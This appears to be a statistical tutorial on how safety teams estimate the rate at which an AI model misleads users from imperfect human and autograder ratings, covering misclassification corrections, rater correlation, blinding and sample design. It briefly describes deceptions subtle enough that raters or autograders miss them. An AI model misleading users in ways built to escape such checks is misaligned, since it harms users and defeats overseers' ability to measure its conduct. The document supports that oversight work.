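A safety team usually cares more about how often the model misleads than about any one transcript. Suppose the team draws 1,000 transcripts at random from the model's conversations and has one rater grade each, and the raters flag 160 with a 4 or a 5. The team might estimate the model's rate by averaging its credences that each transcript is misleading. With a prior of 10%, its credence should be 32.5% for a flagged transcript and 4.4% for one that passed, so the average is 8.9%.

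That answer is too high. If the model misled in 10% of conversations, the team should have seen about 200 flags, and if it never misled, about 150, all of them mistakes. The average is wrong because every credence in it includes the old prior of 10%, which a thousand grades can outweigh together but not one at a time.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Flags come from misleading transcripts that raters catch and from honest ones that they flag by mistake:

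flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the running example's sensitivity of 0.65 and specificity of 0.85, the estimate is (0.16 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.01/0.50, or 2%.

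The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the rate at which raters flag misleading transcripts minus the rate at which they flag honest ones. At J = 0.5, each extra point in the true rate adds only half a point to the flagged rate, so the correction doubles every difference, including those due to chance. The flagged rate has a standard error of √(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000), or 1.2 points, so the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.3 points.

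### Doubt about the error rates

The standard error of 2.3 points holds only if the team knows its raters' error rates exactly. If specificity is really 0.83, the estimate falls from 2% to −2%, and if it is 0.87, the estimate rises to 6%. Grading more transcripts doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it only makes the flagged rate more precise.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula that includes this doubt. Let p be the flagged rate among n transcripts and r the corrected rate. Let Se and Sp be the sensitivity and specificity, measured on m₁ transcripts known to be misleading and m₀ known to be honest:

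variance = [p(1 − p)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²

If the team measured its raters' accuracy on 100 transcripts known to be honest and 100 known to be misleading, the standard error is 7.4 points instead of 2.3. Grading 100,000 transcripts instead of 1,000 would lower it only to 7.0. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity, the share of honest transcripts that raters correctly label honest, because nearly all the transcripts are honest. If the team measured its raters on 180 honest and 20 misleading transcripts instead, the standard error would be 5.7.

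Edwards and colleagues' example shows how few cases can decide the result. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It uses a specificity estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. With no false positives among those 32, the corrected estimate would be 5.7%, and with two it would be −1%.

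Corrected rates often come out negative when the behaviour is rare. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, the lowest possible rate. Because "0%" alone would hide the uncertainty, the study also reports intervals that account for error in the measured sensitivity and specificity.

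### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian calculation avoids impossible rates by giving them zero prior probability. The team starts with a probability distribution over the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, each between 0 and 1. It then gives more weight to combinations that fit both the flags and the results on known transcripts.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, applied this to a disputed survey of coronavirus antibodies in California, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. The survey's researchers had put the infection rate at 2.5% to 4.2%. In validation, the test was negative for 399 of 401 uninfected samples. A false-positive rate of 1.5% is still plausible given that result, and would explain every positive in the survey. Gelman and Carpenter's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%.

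The safety team has 160 flags and 100 known transcripts of each kind. If it starts by treating every true rate as equally likely, its 95% interval is roughly 0 to 13%, and its credence that the model misleads in more than 5% of conversations falls from 95% to about 51%. If it starts with a prior that favours low rates and averages 10%, that credence falls from 63% to about 38%. The choice of prior still matters a great deal after 1,000 grades because the raters' error rates are so uncertain.

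Error rates can also differ between the known transcripts and the ones under study. Gelman and Carpenter allowed for this with a hierarchical model, which treats each study's error rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. They had 13 studies of the test's specificity but only three of its sensitivity. With weak assumptions about the variation, the upper limit on the infection rate rose to 16%, because three studies were too few to rule out a very low sensitivity in the survey itself. When they assumed sensitivity varied only modestly, the interval for the infection rate was 0.1% to 2.1%.

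### Testing a model against a limit

A team may only need to know whether the model's rate is below an agreed limit, such as 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate. In the running example, a model that misleads in exactly 5% of conversations would have 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 17.5% of its transcripts flagged. To keep the chance of passing such a model to 5%, the team sets the pass mark 1.645 standard errors below 17.5%. The standard error includes uncertainty about the error rates.

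The next table applies their formula to the running example. Every row uses 100 transcripts known to be misleading, except the third, where the team is assumed to know both error rates exactly.

| Transcripts graded | Known honest transcripts | Flagged rate needed to pass | Chance that a model that never misleads passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | below 11.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | below 14.8% | 46% |
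| 1,000 | error rates known exactly | below 15.5% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | below 16.3% | 95% |

With only 100 transcripts known to be honest, even a perfect model usually fails the test, because raters flag about 15% of its transcripts and the test allows only 11.6%. Failing is therefore very weak evidence that a model misleads too often. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing the error rates the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they compared.

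### When the team finds no case at all

If the behaviour is rare, false flags can outnumber real ones. The team can rule them out by investigating every flagged transcript thoroughly enough to settle whether it is misleading. If it does this for a random sample of 300 transcripts and confirms none of the flags, the remaining doubt is whether raters missed any misleading transcripts.

If the model misleads at rate r, each transcript has a probability of r × sensitivity of becoming a confirmed case. The probability of finding none in n transcripts is therefore:

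(1 − r × sensitivity)ⁿ

The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing is about 3 / (n × sensitivity). The last column below compares the hypothesis that the model misleads in 1% of conversations with the hypothesis that it never does, which the team initially considers equally likely.

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the rate after 300 transcripts with no case | Credence in the 1% hypothesis, from a prior of 50% |
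|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 65% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 35% |

A sensitivity of 20% is plausible for subtle failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an autograder checking agents that handle transactions flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help there, because its estimate can't rise above zero when there are no flags. *Catching One in Five* estimates the autograder's sensitivity at about 0.2, but an autograder that caught each defect independently with that probability would miss all 23 only 0.6% of the time. Either its sensitivity was lower in that batch or it missed the defects for a common reason. The paper also notes that its 0.2 is the share of defect patterns caught, whereas the correction needs the share of individual turns.

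Finding no case also says almost nothing about deceptions that convince every rater, because sensitivity to them is close to zero.

### Raters, prompt types and transcripts

So far, the calculations have treated the 1,000 grades as separate pieces of evidence. In practice a few raters grade hundreds of transcripts each, and many transcripts come from similar prompts. A hierarchical model accounts for this by splitting each grade into parts:

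grade = model average + prompt-type effect + transcript effect + rater strictness + random error

The statistical model estimates how much each part varies and pulls estimates based on little data towards the average. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 points for prompt types, 0.5 for raters, and 1.2 for transcripts and random error together. If the overall average is 2.3 and the five transcripts of one prompt type average 3.5, the estimate for that type is about 2.7, because five grades could easily be that high by chance.

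Suppose the team draws its 1,000 transcripts evenly from 20 prompt types and shares them among five raters. The standard error of the model's average grade is:

√(0.5²/5 + 0.4²/20 + 1.2²/1,000) ≈ 0.24

A team that treated all the grades as independent would report a standard error of about 0.04. Most of the error comes from having only five raters, who may be strict or lenient by chance. With 100,000 transcripts the standard error would still be 0.24, while with 20 raters it would be 0.15. The team could also have its five raters grade transcripts of known status to measure their strictness directly. The prompt-type term matters only if the 20 types are a sample from a wider range that the team wants to draw conclusions about.

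The hierarchical model has no separate term for a bias that all raters share, so the bias becomes part of the AI model's estimated average. If unclear instructions lead every rater to flag 17% of honest transcripts instead of the assumed 15%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for a model that never misleads is 0.02/0.50 = 4%. Rating a million transcripts would make the standard error tiny but leave the estimate at 4%.

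Excess flags are less of a problem when comparing two models. If raters have the same error rates on both, the excess cancels when the team subtracts one flagged rate from the other. That condition fails if one model's style attracts more false flags.

### From test prompts to ordinary use

Safety tests usually contain a much higher share of provocative prompts than ordinary use does. Suppose half of the test prompts pressure the model to mislead, and its corrected rate of misleading answers is 20% on those prompts and 1% on the rest. Its overall rate on the test is then 10.5%. If only 2% of users' prompts resemble the pressured ones, its rate in ordinary use is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%.

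The combined rate depends mainly on the 1% rate for ordinary prompts, which is harder to measure than the 20% rate for pressured ones. A one-point error in the ordinary rate changes the result by almost a full point, while the same error in the pressured rate changes it by 0.02 points. To estimate behaviour in ordinary use, a team therefore needs many ordinary transcripts, even though pressured ones yield more cases. If raters' error rates differ between the two kinds of prompt, the team must also correct each rate separately before combining them, as Edwards and colleagues recommend for groups of patients.

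Reweighting corrects only for differences that the team has measured. Gelman and Carpenter make the same point about surveys of volunteers, where statistical adjustment can't remove selection bias without strong assumptions.

Prompts left out of the test are a further problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a change in the inputs, such as deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards, can make rare failures much more common. Also, a model that misleads in one conversation in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of doing so in a 300-transcript test, but would do so about 100 times a day across a million daily conversations.

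### Calibrating an autograder on human grades

Autograders can grade thousands of transcripts cheaply, but their scores need to be checked against human grades. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without some transcripts whose correct grade is known, even an unlimited number of autograder scores can't in general determine a model's true score. If the scores have only two levels, they can still rank models, as long as the autograder makes errors at the same rates on each model. With three or more levels, the scores may not determine even the ranking.

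The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a framework for comparing autograders with people. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use an ordered logistic regression, which has cut-points on a continuous scale, like the model of perceived severity. The simplest version is:

position = β₀ + β₁ × grader

The grader variable is +1 for an autograder and −1 for a person, so the gap between them in log-odds is 2β₁. If the gap is −0.69, the autograder's odds of giving a grade above any cut-point are half a person's. In the running example, where people flag 65% of misleading transcripts and 15% of honest ones, that autograder would flag about 48% and 8%.

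The team can add terms to the regression to answer other questions. With a term for the model under test, it can compare models and check the autograder in a single analysis. An interaction between grader and model lets the gap differ from one model to another, so the team can test whether an autograder favours particular models. Some studies suggest that autograders favour models from their own family, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*. Other terms can show whether graders prefer long answers and which items they disagree about. Because the method is Bayesian, each effect comes with a range of plausible values.

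Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their examples show how it works rather than how biased real autograders are. If human raters and the autograder share an error, it also ends up in β₀ and looks like a property of the model under test.

### Correcting with a small human-rated sample

To estimate a rate, the team can have people label a random sample of the autograded transcripts. Suppose the autograder flags 18% of all transcripts and 17% of a sample of 200, but people find that only 9% of the sample is misleading. The autograder overstates the rate in the sample by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all transcripts is 18% − 8% = 10%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

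The same calculation can start from the human labels, which give a rate of 9%. The autograder's flagged rate suggests that the full set is one percentage point worse than the sample, which raises the estimate to 10%. That adjustment should count for less when the autograder is weaker, so an improved version multiplies it by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a weight of 0.28, the estimate is 9.3%.

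*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with Rogan–Gladen. Its formulas give the following standard errors when the true rate is 10%, 200 randomly chosen transcripts have correct human labels, and the number of autograder flags is unlimited.

| Method | Autograder with sensitivity 0.65, specificity 0.85 | Autograder with sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 |
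|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Unweighted correction | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Weighted correction | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

With the weaker autograder, two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than ignoring the autograder. The weighted correction is never less precise than ignoring it in large samples, but here it makes the estimate from 200 labels only as precise as one from 233 labels without the autograder. Using all five grades instead of flags would raise the 233 to 239.

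Chen, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. When a tenth of the comparisons had human votes, 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the weighted correction and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

When human labels are very scarce, the team can also restrict the autograder's error rates to plausible ranges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges derived from the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces random error. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that use one set of error rates throughout, and by up to about 30% with separate rates for items on which the autograder was more or less confident.

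All these methods assume the human labels are correct. If the labels are ordinary raters' flags, the methods estimate how often people would flag the model's transcripts. In the running example, a corrected figure of 16% would still need the Rogan–Gladen correction for the raters' own errors, which lowers it to 2%.

### Error rates from another model

Rogan–Gladen does have an advantage when the share of misleading transcripts differs between the labelled set and the set under test. It stays accurate, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows. A team could therefore reuse an old labelled set for a new model, as long as the autograder's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

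The autograder's error rates may well be different for a new model. Suppose the new model misleads in 10% of conversations, but so subtly that the autograder catches 40% of those cases instead of 65%, while still wrongly flagging 15% of the other conversations. It then flags 17.5% of all transcripts, and correcting for the old error rates gives an estimate of 5%, half the true figure.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison in which an autograder ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the autograder, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The autograder's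 J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single correction could suit both models. The weighted correction, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting it with the results. This uses some of the labels that sharing a correction was meant to save. Even a small measured difference in J doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare the models accurately. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead.

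### How many human labels can an autograder save?

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-labelled answers produce an interval less than 10 points wide. That width is specific to this example, where the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same autograder had marked half of the answers correct instead of 30%, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide. They also compared their method with using the same labels for a direct human estimate. On the chatbot votes, the direct estimate was more precise than their method with any of the seven autograders, though on an easier set of tasks their method was more precise with one autograder.

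Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a general limit. Let ρ here be the correlation between the autograder's verdicts and the true labels, not the error correlation between raters. No unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than this multiple of their number:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the autograder agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The multiple is then at most 2, so the autograder can at best halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many transcripts it grades.

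In the running example, the evaluated model "succeeds" when it doesn't mislead, which is 90% of the time. The weaker autograder in the table matches the truth on 83% of transcripts, so the limit applies, and its actual multiple is 1.16. The stronger one matches on 94.5% and reaches 2.3. High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving, because an autograder that passed every transcript would match the truth 90% of the time and save nothing.

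The limit matters more as models improve. If the model misleads in only 1% of conversations, an autograder has to rate more than 99% of transcripts correctly to avoid this limit. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the stronger autograder would then have a multiple of just 1.15, because most of its flags would be false.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on exam questions and on comparisons of chatbots' answers. The multiple stayed below 2 in nearly every case, even when the autograder was somewhat better than the model it judged. It exceeded 2 when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using an autograder's stated probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped, but not enough to change the overall pattern.

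The limit assumes that people label a random sample and that judging is about as hard as the task itself. An autograder that could look up every citation might detect invented studies far more reliably than the evaluated model avoids inventing them, which could reduce the number of labels needed by much more than half. The team can also group transcripts by the autograder's grade and sample each group separately, although Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

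## How should a team collect and combine ratings?

A team needs human grades even when an autograder assigns most of the grades, so it has to decide how many to collect, from whom, and how to turn them into a credence. Experiments suggest that people who combine grades by reading them and forming an opinion, which is the easiest method, often count shared evidence more than once, an error called correlation neglect.

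### How people handle correlated evidence

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate an unknown number and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable signal of the number. One group of 47 people saw all four signals. Another group of 47 saw A's signal and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group knew how the computers formed these averages, so they could work out the other three signals and had the same information as the first group.

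In one round, the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who averaged those numbers would answer 9.88, which is too high because A's signal of 12 is part of all four. Enke and Zimmermann measure neglect on a scale where 0 is the best estimate and 1 is the simple average of the messages. Over ten rounds, the median was 0.68 in the second group and 0.05 in the first. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the task, but the second group's median was still 0.65. The size of the effect is uncertain, since two variants of the task gave medians of 0.39 and 0.24.

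Participants' answers clustered near full correction or near none. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of participant and estimated that 17% corrected almost completely, while the other 83% varied more and had an average neglect of 0.79.

The difficulty seems to be noticing the overlap. With only two computers and two messages, the median fell to 0. When people received four messages based on the same two computers, it rose to 0.25, although the arithmetic was no harder. In another version, participants switched between separate signals and averages and were told to watch which kind they were getting, and their median was 0.02.

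A laboratory task like this can't predict how far a particular safety team will overcount. The team's members may have more expertise and time than the students, and they can use a spreadsheet. But their problem is harder, because the students knew exactly how the messages overlapped, while a team that notices its raters share an AI assistant still has to estimate ρ. The experiment still gives the team good reason to list what its raters have in common before anyone sees the grades, and to calculate the credence instead of judging it by eye.

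### Grading before discussion

The students could recover the separate signals from the averages, but a team whose raters talk before they grade usually can't, because it doesn't know how much the discussion changed each rater's judgment.

Suppose five raters would have made independent errors, but the first announces a grade and the other four each move halfway towards it. The first rater's grade then has 60% of the weight in the panel's average, and the grades the others would have given on their own have 10% each. The average is only as precise as one from 2.5 independent raters, yet the grades look more consistent than they would have without the announcement.

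Raters should submit their grades before they see anyone else's, including an autograder's. Discussion afterwards can still help, for example if one rater has found that a cited study doesn't exist. The team can check this and treat it as separate evidence, while keeping the original grades for the calculation. If the team prefers the grades people give after discussion, it should count them as a single verdict from the panel and measure how often panels are wrong after discussion.

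Raters also shouldn't know which model the team suspects. Suppose that, in the model of perceived severity, this knowledge lowers every rater's cut-points by 0.5. Raters would then flag 29% of honest transcripts instead of 15%. If the team corrected the ratings using the old error rates, a model that never misleads would appear to mislead in 28% of its conversations. The team can reduce this risk by hiding the models' names and mixing transcripts from several models, along with some of known status, in random order.

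This kind of blinding can keep useful information from raters. A rater who doesn't know that a model tends to invent studies may not check for invented ones. The team can avoid this problem by asking raters to check the citations in every transcript.

### Choosing raters for a single transcript

Adding raters makes a verdict on one transcript more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because the effective number of raters can't exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the second rater adds the equivalent of 0.54 of an independent rater, the fifth adds 0.17 and the tenth 0.06. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that when sources are dependent, the value of each further source can fall rapidly, and even an unlimited number may be worth much less than perfect information.

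Recruiting raters whose errors differ can help more than enlarging the panel. Six equally good raters with an error correlation of 0.3 between every pair are worth 2.4 independent raters. If the team instead recruits two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group but only 0.1 between groups, the six are worth 3.2 independent raters, almost as much as a hundred raters from one group.

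One of the two groups could read transcripts as an ordinary user would, while the other compares the model's claims with outside records. Raters with different backgrounds may make different errors, but the team should check this on transcripts whose status is already known. Anand (2026) found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that language models used as judges disagreed roughly twice as much across model families as within them, but mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable comparison.

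### More raters or more transcripts?

If the team wants to know how often the model misleads, it has to choose between grading more transcripts and getting more grades for each one. Let T be the number of transcripts, K the number of raters who grade each transcript, and R the number of different people in the whole pool. If those people share the work equally, the average squared error of the flagged rate is:

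transcript variance / T + individual variance / (T × K) + strictness variance / R + (shared bias)²

Transcript variance comes from real differences between transcripts and from errors that several raters make on the same transcript. Individual variance comes from errors that only one rater makes on a given transcript. Strictness variance measures how much the raters' overall flag rates differ. Shared bias is how far the whole pool's flag rate is too high or too low.

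Adding a rater to each transcript reduces only the individual part, unless the rater is new to the pool, in which case it also reduces the strictness part. Adding transcripts reduces both the transcript part and the individual part. Recruiting new raters reduces only the strictness part.

In the running example, raters flag 20% of transcripts, so a single flag has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and raters' overall flag rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 0.064 of the variance then comes from differences between transcripts, 0.094 from individual error and 0.0025 from differences in strictness. The next table shows the standard error of the estimated rate, after the Rogan–Gladen correction, for different ways the team could use 1,000 grades. It assumes that the team knows the pool's average error rates and that raters have no shared bias.

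| How the team spends 1,000 grades | Pool of 5 raters | Pool of 20 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 transcripts, one grade each | 5.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 333 transcripts, three grades each | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 200 transcripts, five grades each | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |

One grade per transcript is the best choice in both columns, but the number of raters matters more. With five raters, going from 1,000 transcripts to 10,000 would lower the standard error only from 5.1 to 4.5 points. Sharing the original 1,000 among 20 raters would lower it to 3.4. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a similar limit for models that learn from people's preferences. With a fixed set of raters, some error remains however many examples each one rates.

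The team still needs several grades on some transcripts, so that it can estimate its raters' habits. More grades per transcript also make sense when transcripts are expensive, for example because a specialist spends an hour provoking the model. Ignoring the strictness and bias terms, which don't depend on K, the best number of grades per transcript is:

K = √[(cost of a transcript / cost of a grade) × (individual variance / transcript variance)]

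If a transcript costs four times as much as a grade, this gives √(4 × 0.094/0.064) ≈ 2.4 grades per transcript, so the team should get two or three.

### What recent studies recommend

Published advice on how many raters to use per item looks contradictory. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tested ways for crowd workers to evaluate explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. It found that one or two raters per input gave the lowest expected error for most budgets, and its main study used two raters on each of 90 inputs. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and that collecting as many as 100 could be the better use of a fixed budget.

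Most of the conflict arises because the studies were trying to measure different things. Homan and colleagues assume there is no single right answer and treat the spread of opinions as the truth. Estimating that spread for one item takes many raters. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority's answer, and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. In the running example, a team should therefore favour more transcripts over more raters per transcript if it wants to know how many transcripts are misleading, but it needs many raters per reply if it wants to know what share of users would object to each reply.

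Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence for that advice in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated comparisons between two models, one deliberately made worse, using patterns of disagreement from five sets of human labels. With the pattern from the DICES safety conversations, detecting the worse model by how often it matched the majority answer took 1,000 ratings, and one rater per conversation gave the clearest result. Comparing the whole spread of answers took only 500 ratings, with 80 raters per conversation.

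A safety team shouldn't copy the figure of 80 raters, because it would leave only about six conversations, far too few to represent a model's behaviour. In the simulation, each model gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so some of the benefit may have come from sampling the models more often. The best number of raters also depended on the statistic. Eighty gave the lowest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good), while seven gave the narrowest confidence interval.

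Those simulations also treated ratings of different items as unrelated, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each rating. On comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, this raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. On the DICES conversations, the best number of raters per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100. However, every simulated rater in the DICES test judged every conversation, so adding raters per conversation also enlarged the pool of raters. The variance formula suggests that the improvement came from the larger pool, and a team can enlarge its pool without collecting more grades per transcript.

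### When the team compares models

If the same raters grade two models, their consistent strictness cancels out when the models are compared. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things being rated, from absolute error, which also includes shifts in every score. A team that only needs a ranking can count relative error alone, but a team estimating a rate needs to count absolute error.

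Raters can still favour particular models, and this bias doesn't cancel out. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three people grade eight models' emoji summaries of 290 Bangla sentences from 1 to 5. A standard analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three people as a sample of possible raters, none was significant. The ranking depended on who was on the panel, because one rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji and another did not.

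Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that no number of sentences would make a ranking from three raters reliable, and that 27 raters would be needed with the existing 290 sentences. Even 27 is probably too few, because the calculation seems to treat the whole observed gap between models as real, although rater disagreement alone would be expected to produce a larger gap. Raters may well disagree less about which model is more misleading, since judging emojis is largely a matter of taste.

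A team that only wants to know which model is worse can also ask raters to compare two transcripts. Anand found that AI judges disagreed far less about the ranking of models when they chose between two answers than when they scored each answer from 0 to 5. But the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so the team should show each pair in both orders. The team would also need another method to measure how often either model misleads.

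### When is another rating worth its cost?

A further rating is useful only if it could change what the team does. Doctors face the same question about tests, and de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe a way to answer it that Pauker and Kassirer developed. The first step is to find the credence at which acting and not acting are equally good:

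threshold = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + benefit of acting rightly)

Suppose a thorough investigation wastes 4 hours of staff time if the transcript is honest and brings a net benefit worth 12 hours if it is misleading. Investigating is then worthwhile on average when the probability that the transcript is misleading exceeds 4/(4 + 12), or 25%.

With the usual likelihood ratios of 4.3 for a flag and 0.41 for a pass, one more yes/no rating can change the decision only if the team's credence is between 7% and 45%. Below 7%, even a flag won't raise it to the 25% threshold, and above 45%, even a pass won't lower it to 25%.

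At the usual 10%, the team wouldn't investigate without a rating. With one, it would investigate if the rater flagged the transcript. The rating therefore has an expected value of:

0.10 × 0.65 × 12 − 0.90 × 0.15 × 4 = 0.24 hours

At a credence of 10%, a rating is worth about 14 minutes, so it is worth getting if it takes the equivalent of 10 minutes but not if it takes 20. At 10 minutes per rating, the range of credences in which ratings are worthwhile narrows to between 9% and 43%.

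A second rating is worth less when the two raters' errors are correlated. After one flag, the team's credence is 32.5%, so it would investigate. A second rater can change that decision only by passing the transcript. If the raters' errors were independent, the second rating would be worth about 56 minutes. With an error correlation of ρ, it is worth 1 − ρ times as much, or 39 minutes at ρ = 0.3, because raters who share errors disagree less often. When they do disagree, the second rater's pass is as strong evidence as it would be if their errors were independent.

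Two ratings could sometimes change a decision that one could not. Two flags at ρ = 0.3, for example, would raise a credence of 5% to 30%. But two flags occur so rarely that a plan to get one rating, and a second if the first is a flag, has an expected value of less than 4 minutes, before subtracting the time the ratings take.

The team should calculate its threshold from explicit harms and benefits, because a threshold chosen by feel can differ tenfold from one based on stated values. De Rooij and colleagues report that doctors' intuitive thresholds for treating tuberculosis were between 20% and 50%, while calculations based on the harms and benefits gave 2% to 3%. Doctors may mind harm from an unnecessary treatment more than harm from a missed disease. The calculations may also have left out consequences that matter to doctors, so the gap doesn't prove that the doctors were wrong.

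### A procedure

The following steps apply these ideas to a single transcript that three raters have given a 4, a 4 and a 2.

1. **State the claim.** The team writes down what would make the transcript misleading and what it will do if its credence passes the threshold. Here it keeps the definition of "misleading" from the running example and will investigate above 25%.

2. **Fix the prior.** It does this before seeing any grades. The earlier audits suggest 10%, but the model has changed since then, so the team also considers 5% and 20%.

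3. **Estimate the likelihoods.** The team uses its raters' record on transcripts of known status. Here the running table gives ratios of 3.5, 3.5 and 0.33, which multiply to 4.1.

4. **Choose a range for ρ.** If the team has too few transcripts of known status to measure ρ, its members can each write down an estimate after listing what the raters share. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of getting people to judge how strongly two quantities are related, and simply asking for a correlation was the most accurate. Their experiments didn't concern raters' errors in particular, so the range should be wide. The team settles on 0.1 to 0.5 before it sees the grades, so that nobody can choose a value to suit the result.

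5. **Update.** The raters grade separately, and the team applies the effective-number formula. At ρ = 0.3, three raters' combined log likelihood ratio is divided by 1.6, which reduces the ratio from 4.1 to 2.4. For a claim about the whole model, the team would instead use the Bayesian version of the Rogan–Gladen correction.

6. **Report the range.** The team gives the credence for each combination of prior and ρ, along with the grades themselves, so that readers with other assumptions can redo the calculation.

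| Prior | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| 10% | 26% | 21% | 18% |
| 20% | 45% | 38% | 34% |

In this case, uncertainty about the prior matters more than uncertainty about ρ. Across the whole range of ρ, the team should investigate if the prior is 20% and shouldn't if it is 5%. With a prior of 10%, it should investigate only if ρ is below about 0.14. Another rating is most useful when the credence is close to the threshold, so the team has good reason to get one before deciding, preferably from someone who will check the transcript's citations.
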